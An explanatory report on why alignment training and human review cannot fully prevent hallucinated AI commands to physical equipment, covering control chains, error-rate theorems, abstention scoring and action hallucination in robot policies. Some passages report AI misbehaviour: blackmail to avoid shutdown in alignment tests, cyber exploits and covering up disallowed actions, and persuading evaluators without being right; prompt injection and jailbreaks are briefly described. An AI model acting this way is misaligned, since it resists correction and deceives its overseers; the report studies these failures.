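# Why model alignment and human review cannot eliminate hallucination-driven control errors in physical systems

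## What is a hallucination-driven control error, and how does it reach an actuator?

A hallucination-driven control error is a wrong command to a physical device that results from an AI model's mistaken or invented information, rather than from an attack or ill intent. The model may be a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to continue a prompt plausibly, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers have begun to connect both to motors, pumps, vehicles and robot arms. In a control system, the next component acts on the model's output automatically, whereas a false sentence on a screen has no effect until someone acts on it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that an erroneous decision can become motion or contact before it can be corrected.

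The first remedies people suggest are better training for the model and human review of its commands. Both can make such errors rarer, but people disagree about whether they can eliminate the errors, and about what a plant should install if they cannot.

### Basic terms

A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by the facts or the input. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, also counts omissions, such as a summary of a meningitis treatment that leaves out one of the two drugs. The paper attributes hallucinations to how language models generate text. A model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text and usually picks among them at random according to those probabilities, so it may recall a fact correctly only 99 percent of the time. Turning off the randomness does not eliminate the errors, because the model may still answer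 most phrasings of a question correctly and a few wrongly. One of the paper's own references, supplied by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is an example. No paper by the named author supports the claim, and the article keeps the reference with a note saying so.

Hallucinations are troublesome in a control system because they are plausible. Software can reject a garbled command or one for a variable that does not exist, but a well-formed command with the wrong number looks like any other. The "belief" behind a command is whatever value or description of the world it depends on, such as that the tank is half full. The word need not imply a mind.

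An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical effect, such as a valve, pump, motor or brake. Alignment training follows a model's initial training and shapes its aims and behavior. In one common form, people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the answers the raters prefer. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve a command, or can stop it, before it takes effect. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place.

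This report examines the view that alignment training and human review are probabilistic methods, which reduce the chance of an error but cannot rule it out. An independent safety mechanism, by contrast, is an interlock, filter or monitor outside the model that uses fixed rules to block or change commands, whatever the model outputs. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, argues that the final authority over physical action should include inspectable constraints of this kind.

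### From sensor reading to moving part

Most industrial machines already have a computer in charge. A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the sensors, computes, and drives outputs such as motors and valves. A language model joins this chain from above. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, built such a chain for a machine that spray-coats bundles of wire:

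1. The operator asks aloud for the process to start at 20 percent higher speed, and software turns the speech into text.
2. The language model reads the text together with a list of the machine's variables. It chooses among functions that read, write or adjust a value, and fills in the numbers.
3. The functions write the new speed, and the name of the coating sequence, into the PLC.
4. The PLC recognizes the name and sends a job number to the robot's own controller.
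5. The robot's controller drives the motors of the arm, which carries the spray head along the wire.

Robots often have a planner between the instruction and the controller. The model may act as this planner, giving the controller a list of steps, a series of waypoints or code.

False information can enter at nearly every link in the control chain. For example, a fouled probe can report the wrong chlorine level, and the model then reasons correctly from that number. This is a conventional instrument fault rather than a hallucination, but it has the same effect on the pump.

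A hallucination-driven control error can also start when a sensor reading never reaches the model. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of a command to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute. The command is safe while a light curtain, a protective sensor made of light beams, is clear, and unsafe when something interrupts the beams. An interlock, a rule that prevents unsafe operation, distinguishes the two cases by checking the machine's state, but a model that receives only the words of the command cannot. The proof is that both cases give the model identical input, so a model that always gives the same answer to that input is wrong in one of them, and a model that answers at random gets, on average, one of the two right.

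Taukoor and colleagues then tested four open models on 15 such pairs of cases. None could reliably tell the paired cases apart from the text, even with the safety rules added. Once the prompt included the machine's state, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none. The models were small and the researchers wrote most of the test themselves, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The proof, however, holds for any model. In some replies, the models mentioned that values were missing and then assumed them, hallucinating facts to fill a gap in the input.

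A model can mistranslate a command even when it has all the information it needs. On a test bench with four machine parameters, Hofmann and colleagues told GPT-5 to reduce a motor's speed by 10. GPT-5 left out the minus sign, and the controller carried out the command, raising the speed by 10. Across five models, between 90 and 98 percent of 50 commands were translated correctly. The error fits the definition of hallucination above because the output was plausible and the input did not support it, though whether to call a dropped minus sign a hallucination is partly a matter of judgment.

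Errors can also arise when a model reads the feedback from its own actions. Another model, Qwen3 32B, made the same adjustment twice, raising a speed by 40 instead of 20. According to Hofmann and colleagues, the model probably misread the report of its first action. In a VLA, which turns images into movement, the error may be an action hallucination, a generated action that breaks physical laws or the constraints of the environment when carried out.

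The low-level controller does not repair any of this, because its job is to follow the values it receives. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, put this into equations for the arrangement they recommend, with the model as a slow supervisor above a fast controller. From time to time the model issues parameters θ, such as a target level or a limit. The controller runs at millisecond rates and uses those parameters until the next set arrives, seconds or minutes later. Du and Chan split the parameters into an ideal value and an error,

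θ = θ₀ + δ,

where δ stands for the hallucination. If the controller's output changes by at most L units for each unit of change in its parameters, the resulting error Δu in the signal to the device obeys

‖Δu‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

A small hallucination therefore causes a small disturbance, and control theory has good tools for small disturbances. For large ones, Du and Chan assume only that they are improbable:

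P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε).

The chance of an error larger than ε is at most β(ε), and β may fall slowly as ε grows. The stability result that follows is presented as a design template rather than a theorem. Stability wouldn't ensure the right chlorine level anyway, since a controller that holds the chlorine steadily at the wrong level is also stable. A model call that times out does less damage than a hallucination, because the controller keeps the previous value after a timeout, whereas a hallucination overwrites it.

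### How it differs from attack, misuse and bad intent

A model can also open the valve for reasons other than hallucination. Russinovich and colleagues treat two of these, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks, separately from hallucination. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email or a maintenance log. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's safeguards. In plain misuse, an operator asks for a harmful dose and the model delivers it as asked. A model with bad intent would issue the harmful command on purpose, in pursuit of an aim its operators do not share.

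Nobody intends the harm in a hallucination-driven control error. The request is honest, so passwords and filters against malicious text do not help. A model trained to care about safe water can still be wrong about how much chlorine the water contains. A good score against attackers does not rule out such errors either. When Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a new robot model in November 2026, it also published a test made of hundreds of harmful prompts disguised as normal requests. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 percent of them, against 82 percent for an earlier model. The test measures resistance to deception by people, so a robot with a perfect score could still misjudge which bin is empty.

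An interlock applies the same rule to every command, whether it came from an attacker, a careless operator or a hallucinating model. For example, the machine must not start while its light curtain is interrupted.

### Where models command equipment today

The most remote case is on Mars. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan two drives of the Perseverance rover. Claude identified boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and slope data and produced a path with waypoints. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them. The rover drove 210 meters on one day and 246 meters two days later. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers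 NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, so nobody on Earth could have stopped the rover in time. Engineers therefore had to check the commands beforehand, and a drive every two days left them time to do so.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's new model as the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed. One model tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. 凤凰网 noted that Google did not disclose the number of attempts. The success rate also doesn't distinguish slipped grips from cases where the system was wrong about which bracket came next.

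For one field there is a systematic count. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in building heating, ventilation and cooling. They sorted the studies by who is responsible for the physical decision:

- the model advises and a person decides;
- the model produces something, such as code or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before use;
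- the model issues commands on its own where little is at stake, such as comfort settings;
- the model issues commands on its own where safety is at stake, such as emergency ventilation or boiler shutdown.

No study fell into the last group. Four fell into the third, and at least two of those ran only in simulation. Four studies ran a pilot in a real building, and none reported sustained operation. In the best-known pilot, a model chose temperature settings for a working office for about seven and a half weeks, using heat maps, sensor data and the occupants' comments. The reported energy savings were 47.9 percent.

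Neubauer and colleagues attribute the empty fourth group to researchers' restraint, which they consider wise because the prototypes lacked fallback controllers and independent sensor watchdogs. Speed is another obstacle, because systems that chain several model calls take seconds to minutes per cycle, and some building control loops need an answer in under a second. The review covers peer-reviewed papers indexed by the end of March 2026, excludes preprints and vendors' demonstrations, and relies on one reviewer's coding. It is good evidence about published research, but only weak evidence of what companies have installed since.

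### A running example

This waterworks example and its numbers are invented. Once a minute, a language model reads the water flow, the chlorine level and the operators' log, then sets a new dose for the chlorine pump. One command in 10,000 is hazardous, meaning it could harm people if the pump carried it out. An automated monitor checks each command and misses 10 percent of the hazardous ones. A human reviewer must also approve each command before it takes effect, and misses 20 percent of the hazardous commands.

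A typical hazardous command might begin with a log entry about a weaker chlorine solution that the plant used last week. The model treats the entry as current and doubles the dose. The new dose is within the pump's range, and the model's explanation reads well.

At one command a minute, the model issues 1,440 a day, so about one a week is hazardous. The reviewer sees up to 480 commands in an eight-hour shift, and on most shifts all of them are fine. Too much chlorine is toxic and too little lets germs through, so switching off the pump is not always a safe response. The monitor in the example makes a probabilistic estimate of whether a command is wrong, unlike an interlock, which enforces a fixed maximum dose. The two miss rates also don't show how often the monitor and the reviewer miss the same command. Both may miss a hazardous dose for the same reason.

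### The argument, step by step

The case against relying on training and review alone runs as follows.

1. In service, a language model or learned robot policy has some chance of producing an output that is plausible and false.
2. Some of these outputs become commands, and some of those commands are hazardous in the state the equipment is in.
3. Alignment training lowers the chance of a hazardous command without bringing it to zero.
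4. Human review catches some hazardous commands and misses others.
5. Several imperfect measures in a row still leave some chance that a command passes all of them.
6. Equipment receives commands over and over, so a small chance per command adds up, and some physical effects cannot be undone.
7. Alignment training and human review therefore leave a residual risk. Where that risk is more than people will accept, something whose working does not depend on the model being right must reduce it.

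These steps have different kinds of support. Given the assumptions, simple arithmetic shows that the chance of an error grows over many commands and remains above zero after a series of imperfect checks. The claim that training can never reduce the chance of hallucination to zero is much larger. Russinovich and colleagues state flatly that hallucinations "cannot be eliminated", but their argument from how the models work and from observed error rates is not a proof. On human review, *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI systems by simulation, treats a person's approval as one more component to test for its effect on outcomes. That is a sensible method, but it does not show how much reviewers miss.

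Taukoor and colleagues prove, in their result about hidden machine state, that a model cannot be both safe and useful without the information it needs. It can still be safe by refusing every command, but it is then wrong in half the paired cases, only because it also blocks safe commands. Constant refusal is harmless at a machine that can stand idle, but not at the waterworks, where the water keeps flowing and needs its dose.

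### Three meanings of "eliminate"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "eliminate", which can refer to a zero probability, a tolerable rate or a demonstrated rate.

Zero probability means that no situation the system can encounter leads to the harmful event. Physical design sometimes achieves this for one harm. For example, a pump can be too small to deliver a toxic dose, whatever the model outputs. Hazard rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion both fail this standard. If eliminating control errors means meeting it, the claim that training and review cannot do so is easy to accept but not very informative, since few things that engineers build would pass.

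A rate is tolerable if it is below a limit set by, for example, a regulator, an engineering standard or official guidance for industrial plants. The waterworks meets that limit if few enough hazardous doses get past both checks. Lowering the average error rate is not enough to ensure this. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, observes that existing remedies lower the average but do not explicitly control how often failures occur in repeated use. Mohandas proposes a method that caps the probability of a hallucination among the answers a system accepts. The cap is above zero, so the method aims for a tolerable rate rather than zero.

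A demonstrated rate is one that evidence has shown to be below the limit. The waterworks might produce only one harmful dose in a thousand years, but its owners might be unable to show it. Fixed rules alone do not remove this problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that even when a checker returns a definite yes or no for every input, a guarantee over a whole population of inputs is still probabilistic.

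*Assured autonomy* (2025) discusses settings where the acceptable failure rate is "effectively zero" and cites a proposal by Cummings to keep generative AI from controlling any weapon until hallucinations can be modeled and predicted. This condition would exclude even a system that almost never fails, until someone could predict how often it would fail.

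## How far can training and alignment lower the rate of hallucination?

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate a large body of text and produces a base model. Post-training, which includes alignment training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a minimum error rate for base models and explains, less formally, why errors survive post-training.

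### A minimum error rate for base models

The proof links writing valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. It uses a model that writes statements to judge them as well, and shows that mistakes in judging imply errors in the writing.

1. Take all plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays, and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements.
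2. Set the judge a test. Half of the statements come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance.
3. Let the judge accept a statement if the base model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise the judge rejects it.
4. Suppose the judge accepts an error. The model then gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it.
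5. Suppose instead that the judge rejects a valid statement. That statement belongs to the group to which the model gives little probability each. A well-calibrated model produces statements from this group about as often as the training text does. Errors far outnumber valid statements, so most of what the model produces from the group is false.

Adding up both kinds of mistake gives

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

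Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the judge's misclassification rate on the question "is this output valid?". The correction |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The correction δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the statements the judge accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining drives δ toward zero, because when the gap is large, just scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's training score.

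If the judge misclassifies 5 percent of the test, at least about 10 percent of the model's statements are false. If the judge can only guess, it is wrong half the time, so nearly everything the model states on the subject is false.

Guessing is all anyone can do with facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model either met the date in training or did not. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often something new will turn up: count the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Applied to training data, this share is the singleton rate, sr. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

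err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The corrections matter for small data sets. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and δ at zero, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19 percent, but a million give just under 8 percent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model gets close to the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

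The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, that users' questions resemble those in training, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The assumption that facts are arbitrary limits the theorem's scope more. The right chlorine dose for a given flow follows a formula, which a model can learn from examples. The strength of last week's chlorine delivery is as arbitrary as a birthday, but sensible operators would include it in the prompt rather than rely on the model's training for it.

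Errors about material in the prompt have other causes, and better models can avoid some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds the one D. The theorem does not cover errors that depend on information outside the prompt, such as the hidden state of the light curtain in the tests by Taukoor and colleagues.

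Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on the error rate also does not limit the assistants that a plant would use. They state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their bound falls as δ, a measure of miscalibration, increases. If δ is large enough, the bound permits an error rate of zero. Post-training can make δ large. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 showed good calibration before reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and worse calibration after it.

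### Why guessing survives post-training

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so a model tuned for high scores should never abstain. Giving the model a search tool does not change the incentive, since guessing can still raise its score whenever the search finds nothing.

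They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. At t = 0.999 it is 999 points, and answers that looked safe become very expensive:

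| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score at t = 0.9 | Expected score at t = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.0 | −199 |
| 95% | 0.5 | −49 |
| 99% | 0.9 | −9 |
| 99.95% | 0.995 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues note that the penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect the harm it causes, but they consider this impractical for general benchmarks because harm depends on the application. A waterworks has only one application, so it could estimate its own penalty.

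Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would make errors. At t = 0.999, it may answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below one in a thousand. If the waterworks' 1,440 daily commands each only just met that standard, more than one a day would be wrong on average, though not necessarily hazardous. The rule also requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy at very high confidence levels, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models meet this requirement. They propose the new scoring without testing whether it lowers hallucination rates.

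### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim that covers every language model, regardless of its design, training data or prompts. In their formal setting, a ground truth function f gives the one correct output for each possible input. A language model is any program that always finishes with an output, and it hallucinates if its output differs from f's on at least one input.

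The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalization technique. The models are the rows of a table, the possible inputs are the columns, and each cell holds one model's output for one input. The proof defines the correct output for the first input as anything except what the first model gives, for the second input as anything except what the second model gives, and so on down the diagonal. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct output for each input differs from the outputs of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that neither size nor training can help.

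The proof is sound, but it has much less practical significance than the title suggests. For any such list of models, it constructs some truth that none of them can match, but a model may still match other truths. For example, a one-line program can correctly determine whether any chlorine dose exceeds a fixed maximum, and that program counts as a language model under Xu and colleagues' definition. They argue that hallucination must be inevitable in practice because their formal world is part of the real one. This shows at most that a model cannot be right about everything, and a plant needs a model to be right only about a limited set of questions.

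A model can also abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to anything else. It never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues would count most of its refusals as errors, because they allow only one correct output per input. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) likewise treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. This disagreement is about definitions. If a hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported, "I don't know" is not one, and a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining, though this makes it less useful.

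Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof and reply that it counts the wrong thing. An infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. Suppose a random process picks the number 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the process picks one of them only about once in a million draws. A model could similarly be wrong on infinitely many inputs that almost nobody ever sends. (Any model with a limit on input length has only finitely many possible inputs anyway.)

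Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use, a suitable training method can reduce the probability of hallucination below any chosen level above zero. This holds for any set of correct answers, even one that no program could compute. Their proof uses a simple program that memorizes every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty output for anything new. Short inputs are limited in number, so a large enough training set includes nearly all of them, and long inputs are rare.

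The amount of data required is enormous. An alphabet of 30 characters allows more than 10²⁹ different inputs of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without assumptions about how language or the task is structured, no method could manage with much less data in the worst case. They present the result as a rebuttal to the claim that a law of computation is to blame when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, not as a practical training method. In their view, the trouble comes from the data or the way the model was trained.

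In physical control, the weak point is the assumption that operating conditions will resemble the training data. A storm, a failed probe or a new chemical supplier produces readings that were rare or absent in that data, and these are often the situations in which a wrong command does the most harm. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch among the known causes of error. Physical control also needs a numerical limit for what counts as "negligible". Suzuki and colleagues take their standard from information theory, where engineers accept a small chance of losing data in compression, but acknowledge that other fields may judge differently.

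There is no general proof that training must leave a hallucination rate above zero. But no known training method reaches zero for a model that usefully answers open-ended questions, or guarantees a particular low rate when conditions change. Step 3 of the argument, that alignment training makes a hazardous command less likely but not impossible, therefore rests mainly on measurement.

### When the model sends no command

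In a conversation, an answer of "I don't know" delays the user, but in a control system the equipment keeps running and something has to determine what it does next. The controller may keep the previous setting, hand the decision to an operator, or put the system in a safe state, in which it can do no harm, such as by stopping a motor.

Keeping the previous setting is still a decision about the dose. Suppose the flow through the waterworks rises by half while the model abstains. The pump keeps adding the same amount of chlorine per minute, so the concentration falls by a third. This may not matter for a minute, but germs could get through if it lasts all night.

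The scoring rule can include this cost. Let a right command earn 1 point, a wrong one lose c points, and no command lose a points. Acting is then better than abstaining when

p > (c − a)/(c + 1).

With c = 999 and a = 0, the model should act only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure, as before. If the penalty for abstaining is 500 points, about half the penalty for a wrong command, the threshold falls to just under 50 percent, and the model should act even when it is about as likely to be wrong as right. For a machine that can stand idle, a is close to zero, so a cautious model suits it. At the waterworks, a grows the longer the model abstains. Engineers can lower a by giving the plant a good fallback, such as a simple controller that sets the dose in proportion to the flow.

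Abstention also depends on some indication of uncertainty. A model can detect that its input lacks a chlorine reading, though it may then assume a value, as in the tests by Taukoor and colleagues. An error such as a dropped minus sign may give no indication that anything is uncertain.

### Good aims and true beliefs

A model's commands depend on its goals and on what it treats as true. Alignment training mostly changes the goals. When the model at the waterworks treats last week's log entry as current, it already has the right goal, safe water, and giving that goal more weight would not correct the date.

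Alignment training can also reward honesty and caution, and a more careful model might check the entry's date or ask the operator. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training from human or AI feedback reduced hallucinations, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also cite work by Gekhman and others in which further training on new facts first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

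Feedback can reward persuasiveness instead of accuracy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at producing right answers. In a plant where a person approves commands, such training could make false commands more likely to be approved, because they would come with more convincing explanations.

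A separate problem is how far alignment training carries over to new situations. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

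A much smaller set of examples worked as well, although it looked different from the test. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The set contained 3 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, while the dilemma-like set contained about 85 million. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behavior. Training on cases close to the test could bring the test score near zero without a matching improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

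Plant operators could easily be misled in the same way. A developer might train a model on the known accidents of a waterworks, show that it now handles all of them, and still know little about how it would handle the next one. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety in all situations. Their tests also measure willingness to do harm, not factual accuracy, so they cannot show how often a well-aligned model misreads a log.

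When the researchers taught a model about its own constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, training on documents produced better results on tests of recall and hallucination than training on question-and-answer conversations. They suspect that the conversations may teach the model that an assistant makes up information when asked about a subject it does not know. This hypothesis suggests that the format of alignment training can affect truthfulness even when every training answer is correct.

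The effect of alignment training also depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after exposing them to different documents about how they should behave, and the models ended up with different values. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have engaged in notable unwanted behavior, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Their alignment training did not prevent this. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A false assumption behind a command may therefore never appear in the text that a monitor or operator reads.

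### Measured rates in 2026

Hallucination rates on factual questions have fallen quickly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, in which models answer difficult questions and may decline. When the test launched in November 2025, the leading models were right only marginally more often than they were wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By April 2026, the highest accuracy the firm had measured was 57 percent, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17 percent. On a revised version of the test in late 2026, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79 percent, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. Models have clearly improved, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the test was revised.

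The 4 percent is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. The two Gemini models therefore declined to answer or answered partially on about 96 percent of the questions they did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of all questions correctly, so it can have abstained on at most 21 percent.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate without knowing much, by declining to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to. Earlier in autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis list, at 1 percent. A model with 70 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4 percent would answer 1.2 percent of all questions wrongly and decline to answer 28.8 percent. If it ran the chlorine pump with the same figures, something else would have to set the dose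 for almost seven hours a day.

The test's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize refusals. In the terms of Kalai and colleagues, this is a penalty of 1 point, or t = 0.5, so a model maximizes its score by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent confident. This clearly improves on tests that never penalize guessing, but the threshold is far below the 99.9 percent that a hazardous command might require. The questions also test knowledge, and a model that declines history questions it would get wrong may still misread a flow meter.

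Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that existing techniques reduce the failure rates of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but that leading systems remained too unreliable for many uses. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those they assessed. However, the earlier models had trouble counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors during longer tasks, all of which directly affect physical control.

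## Why can a robot policy produce impossible movements even with perfect information?

A robot policy, a learned program that turns observations into movements, can go wrong even when it has all the information it needs. Many of the errors described so far start instead with missing information, such as the state of a light curtain or the date of a log entry. In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, Soh and Lim (2026) prove that even with complete information about the robot and its surroundings, some common policy designs produce invalid movements if they try to cover several separate ways of doing a task, however much data they train on.

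These designs start with random noise, a list of numbers usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and a neural network reshapes it over several steps into an action that fits the camera images and the instruction. At each step, a diffusion policy removes a little noise, while a flow-matching policy computes a velocity and moves the numbers along it. The result is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. Different noise gives different movements, so one policy can reproduce several methods that human demonstrators used.

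### The formal definition

Soh and Lim define a function f_phys(s, a) that equals 1 if carrying out action a from state s respects the physical and environmental constraints, and 0 if it does not. For a chunk, the function checks every state along the way. An action hallucination is an action for which f_phys is 0. If π(s, Z) is the action that the policy produces in state s from random noise Z, its hallucination probability in that state is

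H(s) = P( f_phys(s, π(s, Z)) = 0 ).

A robot policy can produce movements that the robot cannot complete, such as a path through a solid obstacle or a pose beyond a joint's limit. If the planned path leads through a table, the arm hits it.

A plan hallucination is a sequence of actions that breaks a constraint or fails to reach the goal. It differs from the "state hallucination" in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where a robot closes its gripper on empty air and then moves to the destination without the object. That robot is wrong about the state of the world, and Soh and Lim assume that this kind of error does not occur.

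### The topological barrier: left or right of an obstacle

Suppose a robot has to get around a kitchen island to reach a microwave. It can pass on the left or on the right, and every path in between runs into the island. The safe actions then form two disconnected sets, called modes. The network is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the noise changes the action only slightly. The proof that such a policy must sometimes hit the island is short:

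1. Take one noise value that sends the robot left and another that sends it right.
2. Move gradually from one value to the other. Gaussian noise has no gaps, so the policy could draw values close to any point on the way.
3. The action also changes gradually. It starts in the left set and ends in the right set, and since no safe path connects the two, it must become unsafe somewhere in between.
4. Noise values close to that point also give unsafe actions, and together they have a probability above zero.

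This proof does not give the size of the probability, which could be one in a trillion. A second theorem gives a minimum. Let at least 2W separate any two modes, with a forbidden buffer of width W around each. Let L be the most that the action can change per unit of change in the noise, within a ball that contains nearly all the noise the policy draws. If mode i receives probability p_i from inside the ball, then

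H(s) ≥ Σ [ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_i) + W/L ) − p_i ] − q.

The sum runs over the modes, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and q is the probability of noise outside the ball. Each mode has a region of noise that leads to it. Noise just outside that region, within a distance of W/L, produces an action that has left the mode but cannot have crossed the buffer, so the action is forbidden. A theorem about Gaussian distributions gives the minimum probability of a layer this thick.

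For two modes with probability 0.46 each and W/L = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.46) is about −0.1, so adding 0.1 gives roughly zero, and Φ(0) = 0.5. Each mode therefore contributes about 0.5 − 0.46 = 0.04, and at least about 8 percent of the actions are hallucinations if q is negligible. Since the two modes and the hallucinations add up to 100 percent, 0.46 is also the largest equal share the modes can have.

A policy can lower this minimum by changing more abruptly between left and right. With L ten times as large, the minimum for two equal modes falls to 0.8 percent. A policy can also lower it by rarely or never using one mode. If 99 percent of the actions go left and just under 0.6 percent go right, the minimum is about 0.4 percent, and a policy that always goes left has no minimum.

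Soh and Lim tested the theorem on a toy problem with no robot, camera or language instruction. Each action was a point in a plane, safe inside certain horizontal strips and forbidden between them. They trained small flow-matching and diffusion models on safe points only and drew a million samples from each. The models still produced forbidden points. The hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the number of strips, and also rose with W/L, as the theorem predicts.

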